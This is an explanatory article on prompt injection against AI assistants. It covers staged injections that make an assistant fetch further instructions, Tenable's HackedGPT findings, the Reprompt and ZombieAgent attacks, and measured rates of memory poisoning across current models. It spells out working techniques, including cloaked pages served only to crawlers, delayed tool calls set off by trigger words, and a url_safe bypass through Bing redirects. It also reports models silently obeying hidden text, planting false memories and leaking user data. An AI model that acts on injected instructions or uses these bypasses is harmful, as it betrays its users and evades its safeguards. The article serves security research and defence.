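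If the model follows the first instruction, it calls the browser tool with the address, and the second page's text enters the context window. The model may then follow any instructions in that text. If the second page gives a third address, the process can repeat.

Reports of such attacks often fail to distinguish three events. Opening a page that the user asked for is normal work, even if the page turns out to be hostile. An assistant that opens a page because of an injected instruction has already obeyed an outsider once. Obeying the text of that second page is a separate failure, and it may not happen. Eight of the nine assistants that fetched the earbuds page did not follow its hidden instruction. Web searches complicate these distinctions because the assistant picks the pages itself and the user may never have heard of them.

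A server log records that a request arrived, but not what prompted it or what the model did with the page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested three AI services on pages with codes inside script blocks, the parts of a page's source that normally hold program code or data. None of the services returned the codes, probably because their software removes script blocks before the model receives the page. In such a case, a log would show a visit even if an instruction in the script block never reached the model.

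### What a second page gives the attacker

The first instruction can be short enough to fit in a blog comment or a link. In his slides for the security conference Black Hat (2023), Greshake suggested that injected text making up about 1% of the context can be enough. A request to open a page also looks ordinary, so a filter that examines only the first page may miss it.

The attacker can rewrite the second page at any time without changing the first. They can keep it harmless until a security check is over, or show different text to different visitors. They also get a record of each visit, since websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. If every target receives a different address, the log shows which copy of the instruction worked.

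Splitting the attack into two stages makes it less likely to succeed, because the model has to follow both the instruction to fetch the site and the instructions on it. If it followed the first in 20% of attempts and the second in half of those, the whole attack would work 10% of the time. The fetch can also fail, or the assistant's software can block the address.

### Demonstrations from 2023 and 2024

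Greshake's group tested whether a model already following an injected instruction would take further instructions from an external source. They used a chat application that they had built with GPT-4, whose web tool returned prepared content and could not contact real sites. They had the model retrieve new instructions from a mock attacker's server, and it began answering in a pirate accent. The group argued that repeating this cycle regularly could give an attacker lasting remote control. The model could also find its instructions by searching for a rare keyword, without knowing an address.

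Rehberger's 2024 tests for Embrace The Red used the real ChatGPT. The user asked it to open a page by pasting in the address, and the page's text then triggered further tool calls. One page made ChatGPT draw a picture based on the user's stored memories. Others made it add memories or delete them all. OpenAI had added protections that stopped Rehberger's older demonstrations from working, but he got round them with minor changes in wording. He reported a success rate close to 100% for the memory pages but didn't say how many times he had tried. He mainly recommended that ChatGPT not call powerful tools automatically once outside text is in the context window.

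In a later demonstration, which he reported to OpenAI in October 2024, Rehberger made ChatGPT keep returning for new instructions. As Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* explains, the user first used ChatGPT to view a GitHub issue, a discussion page attached to a software project. Text on that page made ChatGPT save a memory telling it to keep visiting another GitHub issue and follow the instructions there. Rehberger had planned one visit a day, but for the demonstration he had ChatGPT check whenever the user started a new conversation or typed a greeting.

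ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already read, so a second visit to the same address would have returned the old text. Rehberger avoided this by numbering the GitHub issues and including a counter in the memory. ChatGPT raised the counter by one each time and opened the issue with that number. One issue made it change the user's name in its memory. Another made it draw a picture of the user, which reflected the false memories from earlier issues. OpenAI's url_safe check, meant to keep ChatGPT away from arbitrary sites, accepted GitHub addresses.

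The user in this demonstration asked for only the first page. The planted memory caused every later visit, and ChatGPT followed the instructions it found each time.

### Tenable's HackedGPT findings

*HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT. The researchers concluded from their experiments that ChatGPT used a second model, SearchGPT, to open web pages, and that SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories or conversation. In one test, SearchGPT's response did not follow a stored memory that called for emojis in every response.

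Separating SearchGPT from ChatGPT should have protected users, because a hostile page could reach only SearchGPT, which had no private user data. But SearchGPT was extremely susceptible to injected instructions, and Tenable found three ways to get them into ChatGPT.

The first finding was that SearchGPT followed an instruction left in a blog's comments. The researchers set up their own blogs, put the instruction in the comment section and asked ChatGPT to summarise the blog. An attacker could do this on any site that accepts comments. Tenable warned that someone could spread such comments across popular blogs and news sites, but the Common Crawl study found few injected instructions in users' comments and posts.

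With the search route, the user only had to ask a question. The researchers created websites on very narrow topics, including one about their own team, the LLM Ninjas, so that few other sites would compete in the results. Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that Bing was unlikely to list a page containing only an injected instruction, so the site showed ordinary visitors an innocent page and showed the instruction only to OpenAI's crawler, which the server identified from its request headers. When the researchers then asked ChatGPT about the LLM Ninjas, the instruction changed its answer. Tenable suggested that attackers could use search engine optimisation to reach people asking about more popular subjects, but the test does not show how easily they could outrank established sites.

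The third route was a pre-filled link. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reports that ChatGPT submitted the prompt in such a link as soon as the page loaded, without the user's confirmation. A single click could therefore start a staged injection, in which the prompt asked ChatGPT to summarise a hostile website that contained longer instructions.

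### How the instruction crossed from one model to the other

SearchGPT had no private data to leak, so the researchers also needed to influence ChatGPT. They made SearchGPT end its response with an instruction for ChatGPT. The response became part of the conversation, so when the user sent another message, ChatGPT processed the whole conversation and followed the instruction. Tenable named this Conversation Injection. It works like a staged injection in which SearchGPT's output replaces the second page.

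The instruction may also have gained authority when it passed from SearchGPT to ChatGPT. According to Tenable, ChatGPT did not recognise the text as SearchGPT's and so treated it as its own side of the conversation. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, compared several vendors' rankings of message sources and found that web pages have no authority, while the assistant's own earlier messages have little or none, depending on the vendor.

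An instruction at the end of a summary would make most users suspicious, but Tenable found a display bug that could hide it. The ChatGPT website left out part of the first line of a code block, although ChatGPT still received the full text. The user saw a normal summary and had no reason to stop the conversation.

Another finding was a way past url_safe, which also checked links and images before ChatGPT displayed them. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reports that the check always accepted Bing addresses. Bing's search results link to each site through a Bing address that redirects to it, so links to any site in Bing's index could pass the check this way. The researchers used these redirects to display links to malicious sites and to send out private data.

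In the seventh finding, SearchGPT's output could also make ChatGPT save a memory, which then affected new conversations, whereas Conversation Injection lasted only as long as the chat. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an earlier advisory from 2025, covers the same weakness. A "command memory" contains an order for ChatGPT to carry out rather than a fact about the user. In Tenable's demonstration, the order was to leak private information with every response.

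Tenable combined the findings into four complete attacks:

- A blog comment made SearchGPT add a phishing link to its summary.
- A blog comment planted a hidden instruction that made ChatGPT leak data after the user's next message.
- A search result changed the answer to an innocent question.
- A planted memory made ChatGPT leak data in every later conversation.

The researchers ran all of these themselves. They gave no success rates and reported no real victims.

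### Which findings OpenAI fixed

SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* and The Hacker News reported that OpenAI had fixed some of the seven problems, but neither specified which. Tenable's advisories describe a fix only for pre-filled links. Tenable did most of its research on GPT-4o and later confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5.

| Finding | What Tenable published about it |
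|---|---|
| Instruction in a blog comment | Worked on GPT-5 |
| Instruction in a search result | No fix by 24 March 2025; worked on GPT-5 |
| Pre-filled link | OpenAI reported new protections on 11 July 2025 |
| Bing redirects that pass url_safe | No fix when the advisory appeared; worked on GPT-5 |
| Conversation Injection | Worked on GPT-5 |
| Text hidden in a code block | Worked on GPT-5 |
| Memory injection | No fix when the advisory appeared; shown only on GPT-4o |

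OpenAI took about three months to address the link problem. Tenable reported it on 15 April 2025. OpenAI said on 30 April that all users had the fix, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem persisted. On 11 July, OpenAI replied that it had improved its address check and added protection against automatic submission, based on a header that shows whether a request came from another site. The advisory does not mention a retest.

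OpenAI changed url_safe again around August 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, this stopped the bypasses Rehberger had demonstrated. Tenable didn't date its GPT-5 tests, so it is less clear whether its Bing redirects still worked after the change.

### Repeated fetching since then

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 prominent attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The model itself kept fetching new instructions from the attacker in only two of them. They left out cases in which an agent installed ordinary malware that then contacted the attacker. They say repeated fetching requires that the first instruction persist and that the assistant be able to fetch outside text. The 36 cases are a selection of well-known ones, so two in 36 is not an estimate of how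 common the technique is.

Rehberger's demonstration with numbered GitHub issues and an attack on the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot both made the assistant fetch further instructions from an external site. The security company Varonis described the Copilot attack in *Reprompt* in January 2026. It began when the user clicked a link that contained a pre-filled prompt. The prompt sent Copilot to the attacker's server, and each reply from the server contained another instruction and the next address to open. The attacker could use the server to tailor each instruction to what Copilot had just revealed, so inspecting the original link would not have shown what the attacker was after.

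Reprompt's first instruction stayed active in the session even after the user closed the chat, so the attack did not need a planted memory. Copilot's safeguard against leaking data through the addresses it opened covered only the first request, and Varonis got past it by having Copilot repeat each action. Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time Varonis published. Business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected.

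OpenAI had meanwhile tried to block repeated fetching through ChatGPT's memory. *ZombieAgent* (2026), from the security company Radware, reports that ChatGPT could no longer open an attacker's address that it found in a memory, or use memory in a chat where it had already used a connected app such as Gmail. But Radware researcher Zvika Babo found that ChatGPT could still read its memories first and the mailbox afterwards.

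Babo put instructions in a file for the user to share with ChatGPT. The instructions added a rule to ChatGPT's memory that, whenever the user sent a message, it should read an email with a certain subject line and follow the instructions in it. Like Rehberger's GitHub issues, the email supplied further instructions, which an attacker could presumably change by sending a new email. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, 11 weeks after the reporting service Bugcrowd reproduced it.

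### What ChatGPT will open now

OpenAI treats following a link as a potentially dangerous action when outside text may have prompted it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that newer models are less likely to obey a plain command on a web page, and that attackers have responded with messages that resemble ordinary business. One such email from 2025 posed as a follow-up about staff restructuring and asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every relevant source.

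Under rules OpenAI described in January 2026, ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already seen that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, it looks for another source or shows the user a warning. This makes it much harder to build a chain like Reprompt's, in which Copilot put the user's details into each new address.

The rule is much weaker against staged injection that uses a fixed public page. It applies to the address, and OpenAI states that this does not guarantee that the page is free of harmful instructions. An attacker could let the crawler record an innocent page and then change the text. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also accepts any address in the user's own message for the rest of the chat. If messages from pre-filled links count as the user's own, an attacker could get an address accepted by putting it in the link's prompt.

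## Writing false user preferences into memory

Rehberger's numbered GitHub issues and Radware's mailbox rule both depended on memories that contained instructions. An attacker can also plant an ordinary statement about the user, such as a favourite brand or a political opinion. This statement looks like any other entry in the memory list, and it can have an effect without the assistant opening a website.

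### From outside text to a saved entry

When OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, ChatGPT saved entries through a tool named bio. In *ChatGPT*, a 2024 post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger examined the tool by asking ChatGPT for its system prompt. If a user asked ChatGPT to remember that they liked cookies, the model called bio without the user having to name it.

The model therefore has to infer from the conversation whether the user wants something saved. If it mistakes a sentence in a document for the user's own wish, it calls bio just as it would for a real request.

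In later conversations, ChatGPT loaded the saved entries into a section at the end of the system prompt. The entries Rehberger printed were short statements about the user, each with a date but no source, so a claim from a web page would appear beside facts the user had provided.

### Three routes into ChatGPT's memory

Rehberger tried to plant memories through a connected document, an uploaded image and a web page. According to Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini’s long-term memory*, his false claims were that the user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the Earth was flat. These claims were easy to recognise as the tester's work, like the emojis in earlier tests.

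The document was a Google Doc, which ChatGPT could open through a new feature for connecting Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. When the user referred to the document in a chat, ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory, and it recalled these memories in a new conversation. The document in the written example contained little except the instructions, but Rehberger also recorded a video in which he hid them inside a longer text.

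In the image test, the user uploaded a picture and asked ChatGPT to analyse it, and ChatGPT followed an instruction in the picture to save memories. This was the first version of the attack that Rehberger got working.

Browsing was harder to exploit because ChatGPT fetched his page but would not call the memory tool. He first suspected that OpenAI had added a fixed rule against using the tool once text from a website was in the chat. But he then found two ways round the refusal. One was a page with instructions to create an image and then save a memory, which worked at least two or three times. The other was a page with instructions to wait for a later message before saving anything, which worked a few times but was unreliable. He concluded that the protection probably depended on the model's own judgement. He made the more reliable browsing pages in his follow-up post after these attempts.

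Rehberger added dozens of false memories at once, and a short instruction could delete every real one. He ran these tests on himself and did not say how many attempts the document and image versions took. The tests show that outside text could write to ChatGPT's memory in 2024, but they give no injection rate, the share of attempts that write the intended false memory.

### Gemini and the delayed write

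Google had tried to prevent this in Gemini, which generally did not call sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while processing outside text. In February 2025, Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* how to get past the restriction by delaying the tool call until the user's next message. At the time, only paying subscribers to Gemini Advanced had the memory feature.

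The user uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. The document began with instructions to include a conditional order in the summary: if the user gave one of a few common replies, Gemini should save certain facts about them. The summary also had to end with an offer to tell the user more about Einstein.

At this stage Gemini had not called the memory tool, so the restriction did not apply. When the user accepted the offer, Gemini treated the reply as permission to carry out the order and saved the false facts, including a nickname, an age of 102 and a belief that the Earth was flat. Rehberger then asked Gemini about his age to confirm that it was using the new entries.

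The question and the user's reply were both ordinary. Even "no" would have worked, because it was a trigger word. The technique resembles Tenable's Conversation Injection, since both use the assistant's own output to carry the instruction into the next turn.

A careful user could have noticed the attack, because the conditional instruction was visible in the middle of the summary and Gemini displayed a clear indicator when it used the memory tool, with a link to the page of saved information. But Rehberger expected such instructions to become harder to spot as assistants' answers grew longer.

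Security researchers have since used delayed calls for other purposes. SafeBreach (2026), a security company, describes a hidden instruction that makes Gemini open the windows of the user's home when the user says thanks. It considers voice assistants especially vulnerable to these attacks because Gemini turns on the microphone whenever it asks a question, so users expect to reply.

### A safety issue or a security vulnerability

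Rehberger reported the ChatGPT problem to OpenAI, which closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not consider it a security vulnerability. He disagreed and said he would like to understand the company's reasoning.

One argument for OpenAI's label is that nobody broke into an account. The memory tool worked as designed, and the error was in how the model identified whose request it was following. Developers usually correct such errors through further training rather than by fixing code.

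Rehberger's objection concerns integrity, the principle that only authorised people should be able to change stored data. Without the user's consent, an outsider had added entries to their account and could also erase the genuine ones. On this view it doesn't matter whether the weak point is a line of code or a language model. Rehberger wanted ChatGPT to ask before deleting all memories, to limit how many it could add at once and to stop calling tools automatically after reading outside text. Ordinary software could enforce all of these without better judgement by the model, which is a good reason to treat the problem as a security one.

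The label seems to have mattered. A month later, Rehberger sent a second report with a demonstration in which ChatGPT's Mac app copied the user's conversations to an outside server (Schneier, 2024, *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*). In response, OpenAI blocked that route for stealing data, but Techzine points out that this left the underlying deception unsolved. In May 2025, Rehberger wrote that injected instructions could still trigger the memory tool without the user's consent.

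Tenable gave OpenAI the details of its memory injection report on 30 December 2024 and asked for an update six times between 12 January and 16 March 2025. Its published timeline lists no reply to any of those requests.

Google made a similar distinction when Rehberger reported the Gemini problem in December 2024. It assessed the risk as abuse-related, with low likelihood and low impact, though its product team might still decide to fix it. In Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, an abuse risk is a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. A security vulnerability requires a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent in a useful feature and needs safeguards against large-scale exploitation.

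The low likelihood rating is understandable, since the user had to open a hostile document, overlook the strange sentence in the summary and then reply. Rehberger accepted that such attacks might be infrequent but argued that they could still significantly affect one person. Averaging risk across all users can obscure that individual effect, particularly if an attacker chooses the target.

Google's rules for paying researchers already covered prompt injections that are invisible to victims and change the state of their accounts (Google, 2023). The Gemini test clearly changed the account, but it was not obviously invisible, because an indicator appeared on the screen.

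In October 2025 Google replaced those rules with a dedicated programme for AI products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that it put rewards for abuse and security problems under a single set of rules. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injection alone does not qualify, but an attack that changes a victim's data or persistently manipulates their "AI environment" does. The effect on the user therefore matters more than the technique, so a false memory might qualify but a joke injected into a summary would not.

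Google has paid for reports of memory attacks. In *Google paid me $15,000 for this Prompt Injection bug*, Behi describes two reports by the same researcher. The first, which earned $1,337, concerned an email that could add false information to Gemini's memory. The second used Jira, a program for assigning tasks to colleagues. Behi set up accounts for an attacker and a victim, then used the attacker's account to assign the victim a task with instructions in its description. When the victim asked Gemini Enterprise, the business version, to summarise their tasks, Gemini erased all the victim's saved memories and gave a one-word reply. Gemini typically needed the user's approval for actions such as sending an email, and memory was the only data Behi found that it would change without asking.

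OpenAI still separates safety problems from security vulnerabilities, but it now pays for reports of both. The safety programme that OpenAI (2026) launched in March accepts problems that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. These include attacks in which outside text makes an agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. It is unclear whether OpenAI would count saving a false preference as a harmful action. The threshold also excludes attacks that could matter in practice. An instruction on a popular page could plant many false memories even if it worked on only one visitor in ten.

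### Three phrasings typed into a shared account

*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) mainly presents a detector for injected instructions, but it also reports a small test of memory in ChatGPT and Gemini. They compared three ways of asking an assistant to store something.

| Phrase | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember that" | 100% | 100% |
| "Keep in mind that" | 60% | 100% |
| "Don't forget that" | 40% | 100% |

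Gemini's perfect score includes cases in which it asked the user to confirm the memory, which it did more often than ChatGPT. An unexpected confirmation request would help a user who saw it, but it would not stop an attacker at the keyboard.

Wang and colleagues were concerned about shared accounts, where one person can plant a memory that affects whoever logs in next. They mention websites that hand out free ChatGPT accounts, some with over 37,000 visits a month. In this test, the attacker typed the text into the chat, so the assistant received it as a message from its user and could not tell that a different person would read the later answers. In Rehberger's tests, by contrast, the assistant mistook text from a web page for a message from its user.

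These percentages therefore measure how often the two products obeyed a direct request to save something. They are not injection rates for web pages or files, which researchers have since measured separately on 2026 models. A pre-filled link is a closer comparison because its text also arrives in the user's message.

Wang and colleagues do not give the number of attempts. Every figure is a multiple of 20%, so each phrase may have been tried as few as five times, and the gap between 60% and 40% would then be a single attempt. The better result for "remember that" still fits OpenAI's explanation that ChatGPT's original memory relied on strong cues. An attacker could use whichever phrase works best.

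In the test, the attacker told ChatGPT to recommend a certain website whenever the user asked about a disease. When someone later asked where to find health information, ChatGPT put that site first and explained that the user had said it gave the most accurate answers, though this was the attacker's claim. The false memory still affected answers after the visible chat history was gone, so Wang and colleagues advise people to clear the memory before and after using a shared account.

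### What users can see and delete

In 2024 ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" above an answer when it had saved something to memory. The user could click on the notice to inspect the change, then delete the entry. Embrace The Red calls the notice the main sign that something unwanted might have happened. But it appeared only after ChatGPT had saved the entry, so the user had to spot it and undo the change. The notice also didn't prove there had been an attack, since ChatGPT sometimes called tools for no apparent reason.

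Newer forms of memory are harder to check because they do not consist only of separate entries.

| ChatGPT memory | How information gets in | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories, from April 2024 | The model saves an entry during a chat | A list of entries |
| Chat history, from April 2025 | A background process draws on past chats | At first, no view of the resulting profile |
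| Improved memory, from June 2026 | A background process updates a broader summary | A summary that may leave things out |

Rehberger examined the second type in *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, published on Embrace The Red in May 2025. He questioned ChatGPT about its system prompt and found a profile of himself, with notes on his preferred answer style, past topics and work. His main account had 15 notes on answer style alone. Users could not open or correct this profile.

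The system prompt also contained about 40 recent conversations, with all of the user's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. Rehberger suspected that OpenAI left the replies out partly because they could carry injected instructions. Omitting them would limit what a hostile page could add, but he reported that outside text could still have a very small influence through each conversation's short summary.

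Users may not realise that such a profile has affected an answer. Willison had to repeat an experiment after discovering that ChatGPT knew his location from earlier chats. He complained that this kind of memory adds conditions that can "invisibly affect" what a model produces.

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers. This can help, but ChatGPT generates the answer itself and may get it wrong. When Rehberger had ChatGPT print its saved memories, the output sometimes included items that were not on the real list, apparently taken from other parts of his profile.

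The improved memory shows users more than the 2025 profile did. OpenAI added a page that summarises what ChatGPT has learned, where users can make corrections and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up. Its current help page calls the summary a "high-level view" and warns that it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. A false preference could therefore affect answers without appearing in the summary.

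Users can also check individual answers. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (May 2026) reported that OpenAI was adding "memory sources", which show some of the context behind a personalised answer. The list can include a past chat, a saved memory, a file or an email, so it might lead a user back to the document a false claim came from. But the list appears only after ChatGPT has used the information, and OpenAI cautions that it may not show every factor. The help page describes these ways of checking memory later but does not mention a notice when a memory is saved.

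Deleting a false preference can take several steps. OpenAI tells users to delete a saved memory and the chat where it began, then remove the information from anywhere else it appears, including the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the source in place. Changes can be slow to take effect, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

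Turning memory off does not delete past chats. If the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. A user who removed a false preference but kept the conversation with the hostile document might therefore see the preference return, although OpenAI's documentation does not discuss that case. Some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories, which is easier to check entry by entry. Temporary chats do not create or update memories unless the user saves them as regular chats.

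Gemini's page of saved information has a similar limitation, because Gemini has also used other records to personalise answers. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) describes a malicious website that added queries to a visitor's Google search history. Gemini later treated those queries as the user's own searches and followed the instructions in them. The attacker did not need the memory tool, so a user who checked only the saved entries would probably have found nothing new.

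## How often a planted memory returns and changes what the assistant does

Rehberger showed that a planted memory could affect a later conversation, but not how often this happens. Pulipaka and colleagues published the most detailed measurements in May 2026. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning, because the false memory can lie dormant long after the conversation that created it.

### Three rates and their product

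They measured a separate rate for each stage of the attack:

- The injection rate (IR) is the share of attempts in which the system stores a memory with the meaning the attacker intended.
- The retrieval rate (RR) is the share of stored false memories that the system brings into a later conversation.
- The adversarial usage rate (AUR) is the share of later conversations in which a retrieved false memory changes what the assistant does.

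The overall success rate is the product of the three:

$$\text{end-to-end success} = \text{IR} \times \text{RR} \times \text{AUR}$$

The usage rate covers only conversations where the false memory is already in the context window, so the share of all attacks that work can be much lower. If the assistant stored only one false memory in ten, a usage rate of 80% would mean that at most 8% of attacks work.

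Researchers define a successful attack in different ways. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) counts an attack as successful once the memory store contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) also requires the memory to change the agent's behaviour. The same attack could therefore score, for example, 90% under the first definition and 40% under the second.

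### Getting the memory stored

Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory for the assistant to store. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court rulings, emails, patents and program code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was what the researchers call a behaviour goal, about the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances, such as a favourite soft drink or a large credit card debt. The other 200 used agent-action goals, which concern what an assistant does with its tools, such as a rule to upload every finished file to an outside address.

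In each test, a simulated user asked an ordinary question about the document, which contained a reusable instruction to save the false memory. Half of these users already had genuine memories. To develop the instruction, the researchers had one language model propose wordings and another criticise them, over many rounds of trials on a practice model. The resulting instruction reads like a note from the user, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer a passage's role largely from its style. For comparison, the researchers also tried a simpler attack from earlier work, a fake user review containing the false memory.

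The table shows the injection rates for models that write their own memories with a tool and have no added defences.

| Model | Behaviour goals: fake review | Behaviour goals: optimised instruction | Agent actions: fake review | Agent actions: optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 2.5% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
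| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 37.0% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 59.5% | 88.5% |

The fake review never worked on Claude and almost never worked on the two GPT models, but it often worked on the other three models. Testing GPT-5.5 only with the review would have made it look nearly immune, although the optimised instruction worked almost every time. The 99.8% figure is an equally misleading guide to how often an amateur's hidden text would work.

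In a smaller test with 30 examples, explicit requests to save something worked on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in 96–98% of cases on average, while indirect hints worked in 3–8%. An ordinary advertising claim on a web page is therefore unlikely to become a false memory by accident.

Agent-action goals were harder to plant, especially in Claude. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more sensitive to obviously dangerous requests than to statements that resemble normal preferences. The researchers refined the attack's instruction only on behaviour goals, which may also have contributed.

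Claude was also the model most likely to tell the user how it had handled the hidden request. When it stored nothing, it openly refused the request in 42% of behaviour cases and 61% of agent-action cases. The two GPT models did so in about 3% of cases or fewer, and usually answered the user's question without mentioning the request. When Claude complied, it typically announced that it had saved the memory and carried on.

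The researchers repeated the test with a separate program, modelled on Mem0, that wrote the memories after the conversation. This lowered the injection rate for every model, because the program received only the user's question and the assistant's answer, so the false claim had to appear in the answer to be stored. On behaviour goals, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 99.8% to 75.0%, and Claude's fell from 64.2% to 13.6%. The rate also depended on which model ran the program. Across five models, the average ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main results used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model with the highest injection rate of the five.

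### What happened in later conversations

For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues used 400 of the false memories, 200 of each kind. Claude had stored too few agent-action memories in the first test, so they asked each model directly to save the memories, which gave them realistic wording. When a model refused, they used another model's wording. Claude refused 43.5% of the agent-action requests even though they came straight from the user.

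The researchers then started a new conversation without the original document. They tested behaviour goals in a chat of three to six turns, and agent actions in a task in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Half of the conversations were on a subject related to the false memory but did not reveal it, and the other half were on an unrelated subject.

In the retrieval test, a small model, gpt-oss-20b, received the user's question and the list of memories and chose the relevant ones. In the usage test, the false memory was placed in the context window, and another model judged whether the memory had affected the result.

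With related questions, GPT-5.5 had a retrieval rate of 92% and a usage rate of 54% on behaviour goals. The estimate for the whole attack is therefore:

$$0.998 \times 0.92 \times 0.54 \approx 0.50$$

The attack would therefore affect about half of later conversations on the subject. It fails mostly at the last stage, where GPT-5.5 has the false memory in its context window but answers without using it.

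For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on agent actions, also with related requests, the result is very different:

$$0.065 \times 0.94 \times 0.60 \approx 0.04$$

Claude's advantage here comes almost entirely from storing false memories less often. Once the memory was in context, Claude acted on it in 60% of the related tasks, so a false memory that got in by another route could still do harm.

These products are estimates because the researchers measured the stages separately. Multiplying the rates gives the exact result only if each stage is tested on the cases that survived the previous one. In an appendix, the researchers followed the same memories through all three stages for five of the models. The table compares those coupled results with the products of the separate rates and covers only related questions.

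| Model | Behaviour goals: product | Behaviour goals: coupled | Agent actions: product | Agent actions: coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 41% | 79% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 58% | 69% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 52% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 74% | 57% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67% | 69% | 63% | 66% |

The two methods mostly agree to within about ten percentage points. GPT-5.4's agent-action results differ more, mainly because it stored 81% of the memories in the coupled test instead of 97%. Each coupled figure is based on 100 cases, so Claude's 3% represents three false memories, all of which it later retrieved and used.

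On behaviour goals, the coupled rate is higher than the product of the separate rates for all five models. One likely reason is that retrieval and usage both depend on relevance. If the retrieval model leaves a memory out because it has little to do with the question, the assistant would probably have ignored it anyway, so multiplying the separate rates counts the same irrelevance twice. GPT-5.5 used 61% of the memories that the retrieval model selected in the coupled test.

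The usage rates for behaviour goals also include weak effects. The judge rated each conversation from 1 (no influence) to 4, and any rating above 1 counted as usage. GPT-5.5 showed some influence in 54 of the 100 related conversations, but strong influence (a rating of 3 or 4) in only 37. Counting only the strong cases would reduce the estimate from about 50% to 34%. The judge's ratings agreed substantially with those of human reviewers.

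### Why unrelated questions rarely bring the memory back

On unrelated questions, the retrieval model selected only 3–8% of the false behaviour memories. Even when the researchers put such a memory in context, the assistants used it in only 0–6% of conversations. The success rate for both steps together was 0–1%.

If a planted memory says that the user prefers a certain brand of heat pump, the retrieval model is unlikely to select it for a question about holiday reading, and it wouldn't fit naturally into the answer. When the user asks about heating, the same entry looks like information the assistant is supposed to use to personalise its answer. Pulipaka and colleagues call this contextual assimilation. Following the false preference seems to be part of helping the user, so the assistant doesn't have to choose between the user and the attacker.

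Some systems find memories by comparing their wording with the question and always return a fixed number of the closest matches. The researchers tested this method with 40–60 memories per user. When the system returned 15 memories, it included the false behaviour memory on 34–44% of unrelated questions, not much more often than random selection would. When it returned five, the rate fell to 3–6%.

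An assistant can also load every saved memory into every conversation, as ChatGPT did when Rehberger examined it in 2024. A planted memory then always reaches the model, and only the model's own judgement can stop it from affecting what the assistant does. GPT-5.5's judgement was enough on unrelated behaviour questions, where its usage rate was zero.

Agent-action memories are harder to keep out of unrelated tasks. The retrieval model selected 13–18% of them for such tasks, and the wording-based system returned at least 98% even when it could pick only five memories. Many of these memories are rules about finishing, saving or sending work, which resemble almost any request to an agent. When every memory was in context, the models acted on the agent-action memories in 6–17% of unrelated tasks.

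For one user over several months, a rate like 13% could mean that about one planted memory in eight affects nearly every task, or that each memory occasionally affects a task. The researchers tested each memory in only one later conversation, so their results cannot distinguish these cases. The rates also apply only after a user has given the assistant a hostile document, so they do not measure how many people are affected.

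### Checks on live websites

All the tests so far used simulated assistants, with system prompts that Pulipaka and colleagues had reconstructed partly from leaked copies. To check the simulation, they manually tried 25 attacks per product that had worked in it on the real websites.

| Website | False memories stored |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24 of 25 |
| Claude | 24 of 25 |
| Kimi | 22 of 25 |
| Gemini | 16 of 25 |

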